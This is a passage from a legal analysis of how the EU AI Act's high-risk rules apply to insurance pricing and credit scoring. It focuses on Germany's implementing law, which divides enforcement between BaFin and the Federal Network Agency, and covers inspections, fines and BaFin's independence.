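According to older EIOPA figures cited in Insurance Business' *Proposed AI guidance may create hidden burdens*, 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. Point 5(c) therefore mostly leaves out the part of the industry where AI was more common, though the figures cover all uses of AI, not only pricing.

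In February, EIOPA (2026) published a newer survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries, but it covered only generative AI. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of the insurers had introduced the technology and another 23% planned to within three years. Most applications were still trials. Of the reported uses, 64% were internal, such as extracting data from medical reports or assisting underwriters, and 36% dealt with customers, such as chatbots. Insurers named false output as the main risk and relied heavily on outside suppliers. The share with a dedicated AI policy had risen from a quarter in 2023 to 49%.

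Some of the internal tools may fall under point 5(c) even if they don't appear to, because linked components can count as one system under the draft guidelines. A tool that only copies laboratory values from a medical report into a form may remain outside the high-risk category. A tool that summarises the report and highlights reasons to refuse cover would probably be high-risk if its summary feeds into the insurer's risk assessment.

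### The dispute over the list

In its *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe asked for strict rules to explicitly cover some "genuinely high-impact cases" outside point 5(c), including compulsory motor liability insurance and decisions based on shared fraud databases. A driver who cannot afford liability cover cannot legally drive and could lose a job that requires driving. A false entry in a shared database could follow a customer from one insurer to the next.

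In 2026 the association argued that classification should depend on the substance of the risk, not on whether a product is legally life, health or non-life insurance. Together with its position on traditional models, this would make the high-risk category cover more products but fewer techniques.

Insurers worry more about overlapping rules. Their European federation, Insurance Europe, responded to EIOPA's draft Opinion in May 2025 by warning that EIOPA's interpretations could create expectations beyond existing law, according to Insurance Business. It asked for more proportionality and for clearer distinctions between internal and customer-facing tools, and between firms that develop AI and firms that use it. Other respondents feared that the references to Solvency II and the IDD would widen the reach of those laws, according to DLA Piper. EIOPA answered that the Opinion does not extend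 the AI Act's requirements and that its impact assessment is separate from the Act's high-risk classification.

The same concern counts against listing motor insurance, because the insurer would have to self-assess and register a tariff for which supervisors already expect similar controls. The actuaries wanted motor liability covered but also warned against duplicating the controls under Solvency II, DORA and data protection law. However, the Opinion only calls for proportionate efforts under existing law, whereas a listing would give customers enforceable protection designed for AI.

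The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only if they pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on a consultation with 547 responses. About a fifth of respondents wanted to change or extend the list, and some criticised the absence of motor, home, professional liability and disability insurance. The draft guidelines may cover some disability insurance, since they count accident and sickness cover as health insurance. Many member states considered any change premature.

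The Commission left the list unchanged. Its AI Office will monitor the uses around point 5 and collect evidence of actual harm, which could later justify an addition. That evidence may be slow to appear for motor insurance. A driver who pays too much because of a biased tariff may never find out, and the insurer has no duty to report it because the AI Act requires serious incident reports only for high-risk systems.

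## The German implementing law and BaFin's role

Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, a country's financial supervisor enforces the rules for high-risk AI in finance unless the country names another authority under Article 74(7). Germany mostly kept this default. Its implementing law, the KI-MIG, makes BaFin responsible for much, but not all, of the AI that financial firms use. The law entered into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities.

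BaFin also retains responsibility for the high-risk systems that financial institutions build on their own general-purpose models for their services, because the AI Omnibus exempts these systems from the AI Office's exclusive competence.

### The direct connection test

Section 2(3) of the KI-MIG, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), gives BaFin competence over an AI system if a BaFin-supervised firm of one of 25 listed types markets or uses the system, and the system is directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The list includes banks, insurers, payment institutions, asset managers, pension funds, crypto-asset service providers and crowdfunding platforms.

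A further sentence gives BaFin the same task at ECB-supervised banks. The government's reason, given in its bill of March 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), is that the AI Act gives the ECB no market surveillance tasks and generally leaves them to national authorities.

The KI-MIG does not define "direct connection". The bill's main examples are the two high-risk uses in finance, but other systems may also qualify.

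The September 2025 draft from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025), would have had BaFin supervise only high-risk systems. The Federal Network Agency would have enforced the Act's transparency duties, even for a chatbot that takes loan applications. The final law gives BaFin responsibility for every AI system that passes the test. BaFin therefore also enforces the Act's bans and transparency duties for these systems, and it can check a bank's claim that a system is not high-risk.

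### Five systems

| System | High-risk? | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A large bank's own credit score | Yes | BaFin |
| The bank's recruitment tool | Yes | Federal Network Agency |
| The bank's customer chatbot | Normally not | BaFin, if the chatbot passes the direct connection test |
| A credit bureau's score | Yes, if it counts as AI | Federal Network Agency for the bureau, BaFin for the bank that uses the score |
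| An independent insurance broker's tool | Depends on its purpose | Federal Network Agency |

A bank's own credit-scoring system is the simplest case, because BaFin enforces all of the bank's duties under the Act for that system. Software that ranks job applicants is also high-risk, but hiring is not a financial activity, so a different authority enforces the Act there. A bank that uses both systems therefore answers to two authorities under the Act, in addition to the ECB.

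A chatbot that helps customers apply for a loan or make a transfer probably passes the test for BaFin supervision, but one that only gives opening hours may not. A bank that runs a chatbot under its own name is the provider and answers to BaFin for the duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If the bank uses an outside vendor's branded product, the vendor is the provider and normally answers to the Federal Network Agency. A bank that builds a chatbot on its own language model may answer to the AI Office, because the exception in the AI Omnibus covers only high-risk systems.

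SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, sells lenders scores based on people's credit and payment records. Credit bureaus are not on the list in section 2(3), so the Federal Network Agency should be responsible for SCHUFA as a provider. A bank that uses the score is a deployer, and BaFin oversees that use.

Suppose the score underrates people who have recently moved to Germany. BaFin can examine whether the bank's staff oversee the score properly and whether the bank has assessed its effect on fundamental rights. BaFin could also stop the bank from using the score. But the bureau is responsible for the training data, so the Federal Network Agency would have to make the bureau correct the data. The KI-MIG requires the two authorities to share findings relevant to each other's work.

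Data protection law adds a third authority. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit bureau therefore cannot avoid the restrictions on such decisions by arguing that the lender makes the final decision. The KI-MIG requires market surveillance authorities to involve the data protection authorities when a case concerns data protection.

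Insurance brokers are an exception to the principle that financial supervisors enforce the Act. In Germany, chambers of commerce license them, not BaFin. For financial firms outside BaFin's supervision, section 2(4) gives market surveillance to whichever authority supervises them. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee excluded brokers from this rule. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the Federal Network Agency is responsible for their AI systems because of the particular features of market surveillance. The exclusion also covers certain other intermediaries, such as mortgage brokers.

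A broker's tool is probably high-risk if it estimates how likely a customer is to die early and suggests a premium, but probably not if it only compares published tariffs. Either way, the Federal Network Agency is responsible for the broker. If an insurer develops the tool and supplies it to brokers under its own name, BaFin oversees the insurer and the Federal Network Agency oversees the brokers.

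### The dispute over a wider remit

Germany's banking associations and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, both wanted BaFin to have a wider remit. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains the Bundesrat's objections and the government's replies.

The Bundesrat proposed deleting the word "direct", so that any connection with a regulated financial activity would be enough. It pointed out that banks also use AI for financial control, risk management and personnel, where the connection is less clear. If the word stayed, it argued, banks and authorities would constantly have to ask whether a system's connection was direct, which could hold back innovation and lead to bureaucratic checks. The Bundesrat also noted that recital 158 of the AI Act justifies the role of financial supervisors partly by the existing rules on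 governance and risk management.

The government refused, arguing that BaFin would have to build expertise far from its core task and that a recruitment tool carries very different risks from a credit score. It saw no danger of duplicate structures, because each system would have only one market surveillance authority. In its view, the test is clear in the vast majority of cases, and the authorities could quickly settle the rest. It added that Article 74(6) itself requires a direct connection.

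The argument about expertise is stronger than the one about EU law. Article 74(6) determines when a financial supervisor is the default authority, but it does not stop a country from giving that supervisor a wider remit. Germany extended BaFin's remit to AI systems that are not high-risk and, according to the bill in the Bundestag, to firms that BaFin supervises only under national law.

In its reply, the government also concentrates on recruitment and does not say where a risk management model belongs. This may matter less in practice than the Bundesrat feared. A model that only forecasts a bank's losses is normally not high-risk and does not interact with customers, so the Act hardly regulates it. The uncertainty is more serious for a system with several purposes, such as one that detects suspicious payments and also monitors employees.

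### Information for the ECB and other authorities

BaFin's staff must keep confidential what they learn about firms during market surveillance. But Section 9(6) of the KI-MIG allows them to pass findings to the ECB under Article 74(7) of the AI Act, and to the Bundesbank where it needs them for banking supervision. According to the bill, BaFin sends these findings directly, not through the Federal Network Agency, which handles most other reports to the EU.

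If BaFin finds that a large bank trained its scoring model on faulty data, the ECB may want to know whether the same data affect the bank's capital calculations. The KI-MIG does not regulate what the ECB may tell BaFin, and a German law could hardly do so. The ECB asked in its March opinion for a legal basis to inform market surveillance authorities, and the KI-MIG does not provide one.

The Federal Network Agency also has a coordination centre that offers other authorities technical expertise and works towards a uniform interpretation of the Act, but it cannot give BaFin instructions. If the two authorities disagree about when a model counts as AI, a bank could get different answers for its credit-scoring model and its recruitment tool.

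A rejected loan applicant can complain to BaFin or the Federal Network Agency without knowing which is responsible. The Federal Network Agency accepts complaints about any breach of the AI Act, forwards those about banks' scoring models to BaFin and tells the applicant that it has done so. The KI-MIG extends Germany's whistleblower protection to breaches of the AI Act, which may help authorities learn of faults that applicants cannot see.

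### Inspections and orders

Section 11 of the KI-MIG gives BaFin the powers of a product safety authority. BaFin can demand documents, order corrections and inspect a firm without notice, but it may enter business premises outside normal hours only if there is an urgent danger. It can also inspect and test systems remotely, for example through a programming interface, and bring in outside specialists for technical work.

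Remote access is particularly useful for scoring models because it would show BaFin much more about how they score different applicants than a visit to the bank's offices would. BaFin could submit thousands of invented applications that differ in only one characteristic, such as the applicant's home district, and compare the results.

Under general German administrative law, a firm that challenges an order usually does not have to follow it until the case is decided. Section 11(7) removes this suspensive effect for BaFin's orders, including the penalties it threatens or sets to enforce them. A bank ordered to stop using a scoring model must therefore do so at once, unless a court grants it temporary relief. The government justified the rule by citing public trust in financial markets and the fact that most of BaFin's other orders already take effect immediately.

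Orders from the Federal Network Agency are not immediately enforceable by default, but the agency can declare an individual order immediately enforceable. A bank could therefore delay an order about its recruitment tool more easily than one about its credit-scoring system.

BaFin can also become involved before a high-risk system is in use. A firm that wants to test such a system under real conditions before launch must submit a plan to the responsible authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved.

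### Cybersecurity

Under section 10 of the KI-MIG, the Federal Network Agency draws up the general cybersecurity test criteria for high-risk systems together with the authority responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act. Until Germany names that authority, the Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity agency, helps draw up the criteria instead. BaFin draws up separate criteria for financial firms, but the other two authorities must agree to them.

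BaFin can still apply the security rules for finance in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) without the other authorities' consent. In December 2025 it published non-binding guidance on managing the technology risks of AI under DORA, which covers an AI system from development to retirement.

Separate criteria could reduce the overlap that the EBA found between DORA and the AI Act. BaFin could design one test whose results count as evidence under both laws. However, it cannot waive Article 15 of the AI Act, which also requires protection against AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data so that a model makes particular mistakes.

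### Large fines and a small one

The AI Act sets three levels of fines, and for large firms the higher amount in each pair is the maximum:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching the main duties of providers and deployers, or the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

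These levels do not cover every duty, and section 15 of the KI-MIG sets a maximum fine of €50,000 for breaches of some of the others. This lower cap applies to a bank or insurer that fails to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, update it or send the results to BaFin. It also applies to a provider that refuses an authority access to a system's logs, and to a deployer that does not give a person the explanation required by Article 86.

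A bank with an annual turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million if it lets untrained staff oversee its scoring model, but only up to €50,000 if it never assesses how the model could harm applicants. Under Germany's general law on administrative offences, the €50,000 maximum falls to €25,000 if the bank was merely negligent. BaFin can exceed the cap to take away a profit that the bank made from the breach, but the bank is unlikely to have saved much by skipping the assessment.

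The AI Act requires penalties to be dissuasive, and a €50,000 fine will hardly deter a large bank. An order to carry out the missing assessment would probably have more effect, since the bank must follow it immediately.

Section 15 also refers to the AI Act as it stood on 13 June 2024. The AI Omnibus changed the Act one day before the KI-MIG appeared in the law gazette, and one change lets firms reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. A firm that faces a fine over its Article 27 assessment might therefore dispute which version of the article applies.

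### Independence and costs

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, has questioned whether BaFin is independent enough to enforce the AI Act. Article 70 requires market surveillance authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. BaFin is subject to the legal and technical supervision of the Federal Ministry of Finance, which can give it instructions.

The KI-MIG guarantees complete independence only to a special chamber at the Federal Network Agency. This chamber oversees high-risk AI in areas such as policing, migration and justice, and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Act sets this stricter standard for those areas, not finance, so BaFin's position does not by itself breach it.

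The bill suggests that the government considers ordinary independence compatible with a ministry's involvement. The Finance Ministry can take over market surveillance of the federal tax authorities in some disputes, and the bill requires it to act independently and impartially when it does. This duty gives outsiders little means of checking whether a political instruction influenced a case. Political influence would be most concerning if BaFin had to act against a bank that the federal government owned or wanted to protect.

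The firms pay for BaFin's new task. A firm must reimburse the cost of an inspection and of any outside specialists BaFin brings in. BaFin spreads its other costs across the industry through its annual levy, with separate accounts for banking and insurance. The bill's cost summary estimates that the Federal Network Agency needs 43 new posts but gives no number for BaFin. BaFin will need specialists who can test a model for discrimination, and the government expects a shortage of AI experts.

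### What BaFin can enforce now

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so BaFin cannot yet enforce them against credit scoring or life insurance pricing. Until December 2027, its work under the Act mainly concerns the bans and the transparency duties. It could, for example, act against a bank that presents its chatbot as a human adviser. A bank that has not tested its scoring model for bias does not yet breach the Act's high-risk rules, so BaFin would have to use its banking law powers, which apply only if the omission breaches a banking rule.

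The Bundestag committee added a requirement for the government to carry out a first evaluation of the authorities and their cooperation within 18 months, by late January 2028. Because of the delay, the high-risk duties will have applied for less than two months by then. A second evaluation, due by July 2029, must also consider the authorities' resources and the views of firms and consumer organisations. It will be the first to draw on more than a year of BaFin's checks on scoring and pricing models.
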